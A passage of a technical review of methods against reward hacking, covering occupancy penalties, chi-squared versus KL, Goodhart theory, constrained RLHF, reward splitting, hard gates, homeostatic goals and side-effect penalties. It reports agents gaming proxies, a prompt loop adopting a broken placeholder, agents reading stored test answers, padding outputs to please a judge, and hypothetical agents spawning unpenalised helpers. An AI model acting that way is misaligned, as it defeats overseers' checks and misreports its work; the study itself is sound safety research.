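One proposal is to compare the occupancy measures of the agent and the reference policy, which reflect how often each policy reaches each state as well as what it chooses there. Small differences in choice can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes nearly the same choices as the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This change shows clearly in the occupancy measures but barely shows when only choices are compared.

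They also prove that no penalty based only on the agent's choices can give a general guarantee, whichever standard divergence it uses and however the designers scale it. In their counterexample, the true objective favours one state and the proxy favours another, which the agent can never leave. At each step, the reference policy has a small chance of moving from the first state to the second. If the agent doubles that chance from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, its choices stay very close to the reference policy's, but the share of time it spends in the first state falls by about a third if it gives enough weight to the future.

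The two comparisons give the same number for a chatbot that gives one answer to one question, which may be why penalising choices has worked reasonably well there. They give different numbers once a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its early actions then affect the situations it faces later.

They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' frequencies, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Suppose the reference policy does something once in a million steps and the agent does it once in a thousand. This adds only about 0.006 to the KL divergence but about 1 to chi-squared. A KL penalty therefore barely discourages an agent from doing something extremely unusual, as long as it does so rarely.

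Occupancy measures are harder to compute than choices, since nobody can write down how often a complicated policy will reach each state. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network, called a discriminator, to tell samples of the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. A well-trained discriminator's output equals the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two policies reach a given state. The training program subtracts a penalty based on this output from each reward, updates the agent, collects new samples and repeats.

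### Results in five environments

They tested the penalties in five environments, including the traffic and diabetes care simulations. In the diabetes simulation, the true objective is the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. In a pandemic simulation, the agent chooses lockdown levels, and the proxy omits political costs. In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered. The last environment uses a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true objective.

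The table gives each agent's score on the true objective, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength.

| | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Chi-squared on choices | Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
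| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as choices | not run |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its reference policy. For glucose control, the occupancy penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true objective. The penalty on choices left the patient slightly worse off than the reference policy did. Most of the difference between the two penalties came from the switch to occupancy measures, since a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, almost as well as chi-squared. The choice of divergence mattered more for the tomatoes, where chi-squared on state-action occupancy scored 9.17 and KL scored 6.86.

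The pandemic results are much weaker. The occupancy penalty in the table recovered about 11% of the possible gain, and the best penalty of any kind, KL on states alone, recovered about 21%. The penalties prevented the collapse to −29.57 but also kept the agent far from the best policy found in training.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength by looking at true scores, which designers often won't have. For glucose, the best λ was 0.01, a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation. The formula gives a penalty this weak only if r is about 0.98. At λ = 0.05, the median score fell to −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6, even though a stronger penalty should keep the agent closer to that policy. At λ = 0.0025, the median was −93.3. So in the glucose environment, designers who set λ five times too high or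 four times too low would have done better to use the reference policy unchanged.

For the language model, chi-squared was far less sensitive to the choice of strength. It beat the reference policy at every strength tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas KL did so at only two of the nine strengths tested. But the gain was small. A separate AI judge preferred the chi-squared model's answers to the reference model's 52.8% of the time, against 51.5% for KL. The stronger argument for chi-squared is its consistency, since the judge preferred the answers from one of the five KL runs only 12% of the time.

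### Training against the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask a slightly different question. Many possible objectives have a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and any of them might be the true one. Their method finds the one on which the agent would do worst and trains the agent to do as well as possible on it. They derive a formula for the worst case:

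worst ΔT = r × ΔP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − ΔP²)

For the agent with a proxy gain of 0.45 and a divergence of 0.25, this gives about 0.23 at r = 0.8, compared with 0.19 from the earlier bound. At r = 0.5 it gives about 0.04, and at r = 0.4 it is again about −0.02. Both formulas are positive exactly when ΔP² exceeds (1 − r²) × χ², so the newer method can't certify an agent that the older bound would reject. Its advantage is that the figure is exact, so training aims for the policy with the best worst case rather than an approximation to it.

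Liu and colleagues report better worst-case scores than ORPO across their environments and competitive scores on the true objective. The first result is unsurprising because their method optimises the worst case. In a more independent test, they drew 1,000 possible objectives at each of several correlations and scored the trained agents on all of them. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, their agent had the highest average score and the least variation over a wide range of correlations.

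Another version is for designers who know which features matter but not how much. It assumes the true objective is a weighted sum of those features and shows which weights would hurt the agent most, so designers can see where the proxy is vulnerable. The advantage shrinks if the true objective depends on a feature missing from the list.

Their most useful finding may be that the discriminator needs more training to measure this distance well. The original ORPO code updated the discriminator only a few times in each round of training, so its estimates were poor, and the agents still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Longer training reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case scores without any change to its formula. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator detected no such visits by any agent, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed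 rare events.

The researchers also had no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case score. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method avoids using true scores, but a guarantee calculated for r = 0.9 is of little use if the real correlation is 0.5.

### Rare but enormous errors

The case for chi-squared is partly that KL divergence tolerates very unusual behaviour when it is infrequent. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that under some conditions a KL penalty then fails completely. Their argument runs as follows:

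1. The proxy is the true reward plus an error.
2. Under the reference policy, the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Very high scores are rare, but not extremely rare.
3. An agent can then raise its average proxy score by any amount, at almost no cost in KL divergence, by producing enormous errors very occasionally.
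4. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is close to zero.
5. Some policies therefore have an excellent proxy score and a tiny KL penalty, but are no better than the reference policy on the true objective.

The third step is surprising. If the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, errors above 10,000 happen once in a trillion times and average 15,000. An agent that produces them once in a thousand times raises its average proxy score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the gain is again about 15, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Both divergences are far below OpenAI's turning point of around 10 nats.

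"Catastrophic" in the title means that the optimisation achieves nothing, not that the agent does damage. Training may also fail to find such policies. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy score and the divergence would more likely both grow large. Limiting the reward's size would prevent the problem, but it can distort the goal where extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an agent that trades shares.

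If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without bound as designers weaken the KL penalty. The tails of the error also matter when an agent picks at random among outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, the true reward returns to its ordinary average if the error is heavy-tailed, but can keep growing if the error is sufficiently light-tailed.

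Limited evidence suggests that real reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a language model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. An agent that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, with a KL divergence of over 13 nats from its trusted behaviour. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it may have missed some heavy-tailed errors.

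Over-optimisation happens in practice even though light-tailed error should prevent it, probably because errors depend on the true reward. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about answers more than one standard deviation from average. For the rest, it has a light-tailed error, normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores nearly all go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for a high enough score brings average quality back to what it was without selection.

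### How much selection a proxy can bear

Two papers classify these outcomes more formally, but they define "weak" and "strong" differently. Both examine what happens to the true objective among the options with the highest proxy scores as selection becomes stricter.

| | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | not used | the correlation fades, but the true value still rises to its maximum |
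| Weak | the correlation falls to about zero | the true value stays below its maximum |
| Strong | the correlation becomes negative | the true value falls to its minimum |
| Infinite | the true value falls without limit | not used |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, mostly assume that errors are independent of the true objective. They find that normally distributed errors do little harm, because the correlation between the proxy and the true objective fades extremely slowly as selection tightens. Errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true objective's produce the strong form of Goodhart's law. For these errors, their rough rule is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation. That is almost half of the options when ρ = 0.9 and about 14% when ρ = 0.99. Safely keeping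 only the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995. With normal errors and ρ = 0.99, the proxy remains informative until selection reaches roughly one option in 50 billion.

It would therefore help a designer choosing q for a quantilizer to know the distribution of the errors as well as the correlation. Even the shape of the tail can mislead if errors depend on the true objective. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the true objective and the error are both normal and the true objective varies more, the outcome is benign whatever their correlation. But they also construct a case where large errors accompany low true values, and a lighter tail makes the outcome worse. If selection requires a proxy score ten times the smallest possible error, the average true value is about 1/1,000 when the chance of an error above t falls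 as 1/t³, and about 1/100,000 when it falls as 1/t⁵.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from such results that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. The first claim goes beyond the evidence. The theorems show what happens under certain distributions, not how common those distributions are, and the few reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. The second claim is more convincing for designers who have no true scores, since even Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm needs a sample of them.

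### Why chi-squared can succeed where KL fails

The theorem about heavy tails is consistent with the guarantee in *Correlated Proxies*, because the chi-squared guarantee requires only that the error have finite variance, and a heavy-tailed error can meet that condition. For example, the variance is finite when the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The agent that produced errors above 10,000 one time in a thousand had a KL divergence of only 0.02, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million. Aiming for errors above a million lowers the KL divergence further and raises the chi-squared divergence to about 100 million. A chi-squared penalty of the recommended strength would therefore rule out both policies unless r were almost exactly 1.

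Chi-squared also fails if the error's tail is heavier still. When the chance of an error above t is 1/t^1.5, the error has a finite average but infinite variance, so its correlation with the true reward is undefined and the guarantee doesn't apply. The same two changes in behaviour then have chi-squared divergences of about 1 and 0.1, so the more extreme policy gets the smaller penalty.

The protection is weaker in practice than in theory. Very large ratios make training unstable, so ORPO caps the penalty on any single step (training crashed without the cap) and discards the highest and lowest 1% of values when it estimates the divergence. But the theorem's guarantee depends on those large ratios, so it holds for the exact divergence and not for this estimate. If an agent does something highly unusual once in a thousand steps, those steps all fall within the discarded 1%. The cap also means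 that a large enough proxy reward can outweigh the penalty for such behaviour.

### New behaviour and bad references

A penalty on distance applies equally to a harmful trick and to a better way of doing the job. If the firm's staff never look up a customer's delivery in the warehouse database, a support agent that starts doing so moves away from the reference policy, even though customers would benefit. The chi-squared guarantee is stricter, because it doesn't cover a policy that does anything the reference policy never does.

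How much an agent loses by staying close to trusted behaviour depends on how good that behaviour already is and whether better policies lie near it. In the glucose simulation, the reference policy imitated a well-tuned insulin controller, and small changes to it achieved most of the available improvement. In the pandemic simulation, the reference policy imitated a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments had used. The agent trained on the true objective did far better there than any of the restrained agents, presumably by behaving quite differently. For routine work that people already do well, avoiding disaster seems worth a modest loss in performance. Staying close is much less attractive when the agent is meant to find methods that people haven't thought of.

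The reference policy's faults also carry over to the agent. If staff mislead one customer in twenty, a quantilizer with q = 10% may mislead one in two and still stay within its cap. An agent that misleads one in twenty, as the staff do, isn't reward hacking by the definition Laidlaw and colleagues give in *Correlated Proxies*, because it does no worse than the reference policy. They also prove that if the reference policy is nearly optimal, an agent with a positive guarantee is nearly optimal too, but designers who already have a nearly optimal policy have little reason to train another.

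Designers could improve the agent in stages, using each improved agent as the reference policy for the next. But unless they check each new agent, the permitted harm multiplies with every round. With q = 10%, two rounds allow up to 100 times the harm of the original policy, and three allow up to 1,000 times. To start again from a known level of harm, designers have to measure how much harm the new agent does, and the distance penalty was meant to make that kind of measurement unnecessary.

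## Limits and targets on each measure

A penalty on distance treats every departure from trusted behaviour alike. Designers who know which quantities tend to go wrong can limit each one separately and leave the agent free in everything else. The support firm, for example, could cap complaints and refunds and still let its agent look up deliveries in the warehouse database. The firm would have to choose each limit, and its training program would have to enforce several limits at once.

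### Constrained Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. A constrained Markov decision process adds further measures, C₁ to Cₙ, each with its own limit:

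maximise P subject to C₁ ≤ k₁, …, Cₙ ≤ kₙ

P and each C are expected totals, so a limit applies to the average over episodes, and a single episode may exceed the limit. Designers can also require at least k of something, instead of at most k.

The usual way to solve this gives each limit its own Lagrange multiplier and treats training as a game between two players. One player chooses the policy to make

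P − λ₁(C₁ − k₁) − … − λₙ(Cₙ − kₙ)

as large as possible. The other chooses the multipliers, none of them below zero, to make it as small as possible. That means raising the multiplier of any limit the policy breaks and lowering those of limits it meets with room to spare. In practice the players take turns, and the training program updates each multiplier as it would for a single limit.

Suppose the support firm allows ten complaints and twenty refunds a day, and its agent can work in one of three ways (the figures are invented). If it rushes, it closes 90 tickets, with 30 complaints and 10 refunds. If it gives refunds to placate unhappy customers, it closes 80, with 14 complaints and 40 refunds. If it is careful, it closes 66, with 8 complaints and 8 refunds. Each round, the agent picks the way of working that scores best under the current multipliers. Each multiplier then rises by 0.05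 for every unit its measure is above the limit, or falls by 0.05 for every unit below it.

| Round | λ for complaints | λ for refunds | The agent | Complaints (limit 10) | Refunds (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | rushes | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | buys customers off | 14 | 40 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | is careful | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | is careful | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | buys customers off | 14 | 40 |

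After the first round, complaints are 20 over their limit, so their multiplier rises to 0.05 × 20 = 1. Refunds are under their limit, so their multiplier stays at zero. Rushing now scores 90 − 30 = 60, while buying customers off scores 80 − 14 = 66 because refunds carry no penalty yet. The agent therefore buys customers off, which breaks both limits and raises the multipliers to 1.2 for complaints and 1.0 for refunds. In the third round, careful work scores highest, at 66 − 1.2 × 8 − 1.0 × 8 = 48.4, against 44 for rushing and 23.2 for buying customers off.

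The fifth round has the same multipliers as the second, so the agent keeps repeating rounds two to four, much as it cycled under a single limit. Complaints average exactly 10 and refunds about 18.7, but the agent breaks both limits in one round in three.

If no policy can meet a limit, the limit's multiplier keeps rising until the agent almost ignores the proxy. This trains the agent badly, but the designers can tell from the rising multiplier that the limit is impossible to meet.

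### The point at which a measure stops helping

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a language model, GPT-2, and limited the proxies themselves rather than a separate harm. Because GPT-2 dates from 2019, the paper is now mainly of historical interest.

The model read part of a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of human dialogues, and wrote the next line. Two measures compared its line with the one in the original dialogue. METEOR, a standard text metric, scores matches in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other used a classifier to check whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of six other automatic metrics, three for wording and three for diversity, stood in for the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these six so that over-optimisation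 would appear, and didn't intend them to represent human preferences.

The researchers first trained the model on each measure alone. In both cases the stand-in true score rose and then fell, and they call the measure's value at that peak its proxy point. Their main experiments used 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

METEOR and intent are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. To account for this, the researchers fitted a surface showing the true score at each combination of the two. The surface peaked away from the limits they had found for each measure separately, and training towards the peak gave better results. Adding a third measure would therefore presumably require finding the first two limits again.

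Once they had the proxy points, they compared several ways of using them:

| Method | What the agent maximises | Limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | a weighted sum of both measures | distance from the starting model | worse than floors or targets |
| Squared misses | closeness to both proxy points, at fixed weights | none | worse than floors or targets |
| Ceilings | a weighted sum of both measures | neither measure above its proxy point | unstable, and worse than floors or targets |
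| Floors | closeness to the starting model | each measure at or above its proxy point | nearly the best |
| Targets | closeness to the starting model | each measure exactly at its proxy point | the best, by a small margin |

The ceilings are the most literal version of the idea. Their multipliers swung widely during training, much as the support firm's did. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average over training rounds. But developers normally deploy the final policy, which may come from a bad point in the swing.

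Floors help prevent excess because the agent no longer maximises the two proxies. Once it has reached both floors, it can improve its score only by staying close to the starting model, so it gains little by pushing either measure further. The agent with floors still drifted above the intent point, which may explain its slightly lower score. With targets, a multiplier can also become negative, so a measure that is rewarded below its target is penalised above it.

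When Moskovitz and colleagues set the targets 10% too low, the true score levelled off early, and when they set them 10% too high, the agent over-optimised. However, the version with targets held up better than the one with fixed weights when training ran three times as long as planned.

Finding the proxy points took repeated queries to the stand-in for the true score, because the constraints can hold an agent at those points but can't locate them. The first method used ten training runs. The second searched during a single run of twice the usual length, checking the true score each time the agent reached a new pair of targets. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tried, including fixed weights, needs some access to the true objective.

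Proxy points still appear in current work. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), language-model agents worked on software that finds the short DNA patterns to which certain proteins bind. A quick test covered 15 synthetic proteins, and a fuller benchmark covered 53. In the run with the steepest decline, the benchmark score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the agent optimised for the quick test. The researchers could see the peak because they later scored saved versions on the full benchmark.

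### Capping the part of a reward that goes wrong

A ceiling on a whole proxy also limits the useful part of it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to separate the useful part from the rest, starting from a model that developers have already trained on human feedback:

1. They collect answers from the model before and after that training. A new network learns to pick the one later answer from a group that also contains four earlier ones. Its score estimates what the training rewarded.
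2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a short list of features, splits this score into one contribution per feature.
3. They compare each feature's contribution on a small set of known hacked answers with its usual contribution. They flag features that raise the score on hacked answers and do so by more than two standard deviations above normal.
4. The flagged features add up to the hacking part of the reward, and the others make up the clean part.

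Training then maximises the clean part while a multiplier keeps the average hacking part below a cap, typically 10–20% of its original level. The hacking part plays the same role as the cleaning robot's cost signal, except that Beigi and colleagues had to estimate it from examples.

The first two columns of results come from a test in which a second reward model supplied the true score. The third comes from a separate test of over-cautious models.

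| | True score | Proxy score minus true score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty on distance | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Clean part, fixed penalty on hacking part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Clean part, cap on hacking part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The cap worked well, but a fixed penalty did about as well, and training on only the clean part of the reward achieved most of the improvement. Splitting the reward seems to have mattered much more than the choice between a penalty and a constraint. The cap's main advantage is that it doesn't require searching for a penalty rate.

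The cap limits the average contribution of the flagged features, though Beigi and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that hacking stays below the chosen level once training settles. When they used the size of the hacking part to detect hacked answers, it ranked a random hacked answer above a random sound one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the test, so the measure misses some hacking. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked answers, so somebody must already know what the hacking looks like.

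### Gates that no score can outweigh

An agent that meets a limit on average may still break it on a particular decision. A hard gate, like the strict filter on the simulated robot arm's movements, checks each decision and rejects any that breaks the limit, whatever its proxy score.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, explains why he came to prefer gates. He ran automated loops in which language models rewrote other models' prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. An early prototype tried to improve a model that judged code quality, keeping whichever prompt brought the judge's ratings closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then gave no ratings, and the surrounding software silently recorded every rating as 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop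 adopted the broken prompt.

If the loop had subtracted a penalty for malformed prompts, the result would have depended on whether the penalty exceeded 0.04. A gate doesn't require that comparison. In Wahi's later system, an ordinary program checks each proposed change before a language model grades it. The program limits the number of edits and new examples, searches for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still produces the same output format. The grading model can't override a failed check. After a change passes both stages, the program reruns the tests and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen.

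Over about fifty rounds of improvement, Wahi counts thirteen rejections and reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell when the tests ran again | 6 |
| Instruction to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| Scoring guide replaced by a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed a test that no honest agent can pass | 1 |

The six changes that lowered the pass rate had got past both the mechanical checks and the grading model. One lowered it from 88.9% to 33.3%. The two changes with too many examples came from a mistake in the system, whose instructions allowed three examples while the gate allowed one. The placeholder is a strange entry, because Wahi writes elsewhere that the loop adopted that prompt and only a human audit caught it. The count is therefore good evidence for rerunning the tests, but it includes only a handful of cases for the earlier checks.

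The impossible test is a gate whose reference answer is one that honest analysis would never produce, so a perfect score means that the agent has probably seen the answers. The idea came from a faulty test case. Agents that had found stored answers on their computer passed all 47 cases in one set, including the faulty one, while the same agent scored 68.1% without access to files.

Gates also have weaknesses. The search for forbidden instructions recognises only known phrasings. The model that drafts the changes receives the exact reason for each rejection and gets up to three attempts, so it can adapt to the gate. If the reward consisted only of such checks, the checks would become the proxy. Even the rule about pass rates can depend on a language model's judgement, and a rule that keeps every change with an equal or higher score would then keep changes that only exploit the judge. One such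 change filled an agent's explanations with terms that the judge scored highly, which raised the measured quality of its reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent any better at finding problems.

Wahi's argument for gates is more persuasive than his data. He acknowledges that most of his test sets had fewer than twenty cases, that all the models came from one family, and that outsiders cannot repeat the work.

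A gate also needs a signal that is available before the action is taken. The support firm can gate refunds because it can check every reply for one before sending it. Complaints come in days later, so the limit on them has to remain an average that is enforced in training.

### Goals with a set point

Most of these methods still use a proxy for which a higher score is always better. Designers could instead give each measure a set point and penalise the agent for going above or below it, as the targets for GPT-2 did. Living things regulate their temperature and food intake this way, a process biologists call homeostasis.

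Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, argues for building AI agents on this principle. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) argue that too much of a biological good harms the very thing the agent was trying to improve, apart from any side effects. Eating is one example. Other goals, such as earning money, have no natural upper limit, but they tend to have diminishing returns, meaning each extra unit matters less than the one before. In both cases, an agent with several objectives does best by balancing them.

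A simple homeostatic reward is

−w₁(target₁ − actual₁)² − … − wₙ(targetₙ − actualₙ)²

where the weights w set the importance of each measure. With equal weights of 1, missing one target by 10 costs 100 points, while missing two targets by 5 each costs only 50. The agent therefore gains most by attending to whichever measure is furthest off. If its reward were simply the sum of two quantities, it would be indifferent between ten units of one and five of each, and a slight advantage for one of them would lead it to neglect the other completely.

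A bounded goal doesn't guarantee bounded effort, though, because an agent that can't be certain of hitting its target can always do something to make success a little more likely. If the support agent had a target of sixty tickets a day, it could put easy tickets aside to be sure of reaching sixty tomorrow. Penalising the agent for its effort would discourage this, but a capable agent might then start another program that has no such penalty and leave the work to it. Designers could add further targets, such as one for how long tickets wait, so that these tactics would lower the agent's score, but they would have to anticipate the tactics first.

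### Correct rewards and runaway behaviour

*BioBlue* tests whether language models behave sensibly when their rewards have the right shape. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, four simple tasks in text form:

- harvesting potatoes from a stock that regrows more slowly when it is depleted
- keeping one bodily measure near a target despite random changes
- keeping two independent measures near their targets
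- dividing ten units per step between two resources with diminishing returns

Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. After every step, it received the current state and its reward, which fell when a measure went too far above or below its target. The models also had a record of their previous steps.

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku largely succeeded with a single target. When harvesting potatoes, GPT-4o mini let the stock grow and then took too few, while Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many for the stock to regrow well. The worst failures came with two objectives, often after the model had handled both properly for a while.

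Throughout one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first measure within about ten units of its target. At step 31 it began adding 15 units to the second measure, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions it increased the amount to 325 units at a time by step 99. The second measure had a target of 100 and ended 10,978 above it.

With two resources, models often put everything into one. A hint that balance was beneficial helped but didn't always work. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split, but by the sixth step it was giving all ten units to the second resource. It finished with 125 units of the first and 1,105 of the second. If the reward had followed the logarithm of each total, another unit of the first resource would then have been worth nearly nine times as much as another unit of the second.

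*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, reports that a model usually did not recover once it had begun to fail. The design of the task with two targets may be part of the reason. The models could add to a measure but not reduce it, so after a large excess they could only stop and wait for small random changes to bring it down. That doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini kept adding more.

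The published examples show that these failures happen but not how often, because neither account gives failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the failures, which begin at different steps and affect different objectives, and that successful runs would partly mask failed ones. Those are good reasons not to average the runs, but it would still have been worth reporting how many of the ten failed.

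The cause is also unclear. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may fall back on maximising a single quantity because of how developers train them, perhaps by adding up separate rewards. They also suggest that models copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The second explanation seems a better fit for the run in which the amounts went up in fives, which looks a lot like a model continuing a number sequence.

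The models in the experiment read about their rewards but were never trained on them, so the results aren't evidence against homeostatic training. The results do suggest that describing a bounded goal in a prompt, even with accurate feedback, may not produce bounded behaviour. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones could well do better.

### Whether a limit only moves the problem

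To choose a limit, designers have to know which quantities matter and how much of each is acceptable. They settled for a flawed proxy because they couldn't express that sort of knowledge, so a sceptic could say that limits move the specification problem instead of solving it. Much of the evidence supports this objection. For GPT-2, a target 10% too high or too low made the result worse, and finding the right target required true scores. Beigi and colleagues' cap depended on people recognising hacked answers, and Wahi's gates depended on him having thought of each forbidden instruction.

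The usual reply is that a limit can be easier to state than a full objective. The support firm may know that it can afford twenty refunds a day but not how many closed tickets a refund is worth. The limit would also still make sense if the firm started rewarding customer ratings instead of closed tickets, whereas a penalty of one closed ticket per refund would not.

This reply is convincing when the limit comes from outside the training process, such as from a budget, a law or a promise to customers. It is much less convincing when the limit is supposed to mark the point where a proxy stops being useful, because a budget doesn't show where that point is, and the point may move whenever designers add another measure. A firm that is unsure can set a cautious limit and accept a lower score, but it still needs to know roughly where the point is.

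A limit also restrains only the quantity it applies to. If a firm caps complaints and refunds, its agent can still delete old customer records to make its searches faster.

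## Penalties for side effects

A side effect is a change to the world that the agent's task didn't require. If the support firm limited deleted records, its agent might overwrite old records instead, or fill a shared disk until other programs fail, and the firm would need another limit for each. Nobody can list every side effect worth preventing, so some researchers have tried to penalise change in general. Their secondary signal measures how much the agent alters the world, whereas a distance from trusted behaviour measures how unusual its actions are.

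Some tasks require irreversible changes. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare an agent that makes an omelette with one that crosses a room. The first has to break eggs, while the second can walk around a vase that stands on the shortest path. A constraint against all irreversible change would rule out the omelette, but a penalty allows it because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking some eggs. The penalty still deters the second agent from breaking the vase, since that would save only a little time.

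Krakovna and colleagues split every side-effect penalty into two design choices. Designers choose a baseline, which is the state of the world they compare with the present one, and a measure of change, which is a number for how much the two states differ.

### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works if only the agent changes the environment. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the dish. An agent without a penalty mostly left the sushi alone. With a starting-state baseline, two of the three measures of change led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise have eaten it, which is irreversible. This failure is known as interference.

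The usual fix is to compare the world with an inaction baseline, the state it would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline causes a different problem in another simulation, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so an agent that has rescued it incurs a penalty at every later step because the vase is intact. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Undoing the useful result of a task like this is called offsetting.

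A stepwise inaction baseline compares the world after each action with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing for that step. The agent then receives one penalty for rescuing the vase, at the step when it earns the reward, and the intact vase becomes part of the next baseline. Agents with this baseline showed neither failure.

But the stepwise comparison can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both states forward, with the agent doing nothing, and compare the two futures. This requires an accurate model of the world, and they gave their agents a perfect one.

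### How to measure the change

One obvious measure of side effects is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. However, any irreversible action incurs the maximum penalty, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, takes every possible state into account. Let R(s, x) be the reachability of state x from state s. In a world without chance it equals γⁿ, where n is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ (gamma) is a discount slightly below 1. It is zero if there is no route. For a current state s and a baseline b, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all N states:

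(1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

In a third simulation, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it into a corner closes off every state in which the box is somewhere else, while pushing it sideways closes off far fewer. With relative reachability, the agent took the slightly longer route and pushed the box sideways. The simpler measure penalised both moves equally because both were irreversible, so the agent pushed the box into the corner.

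Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

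penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

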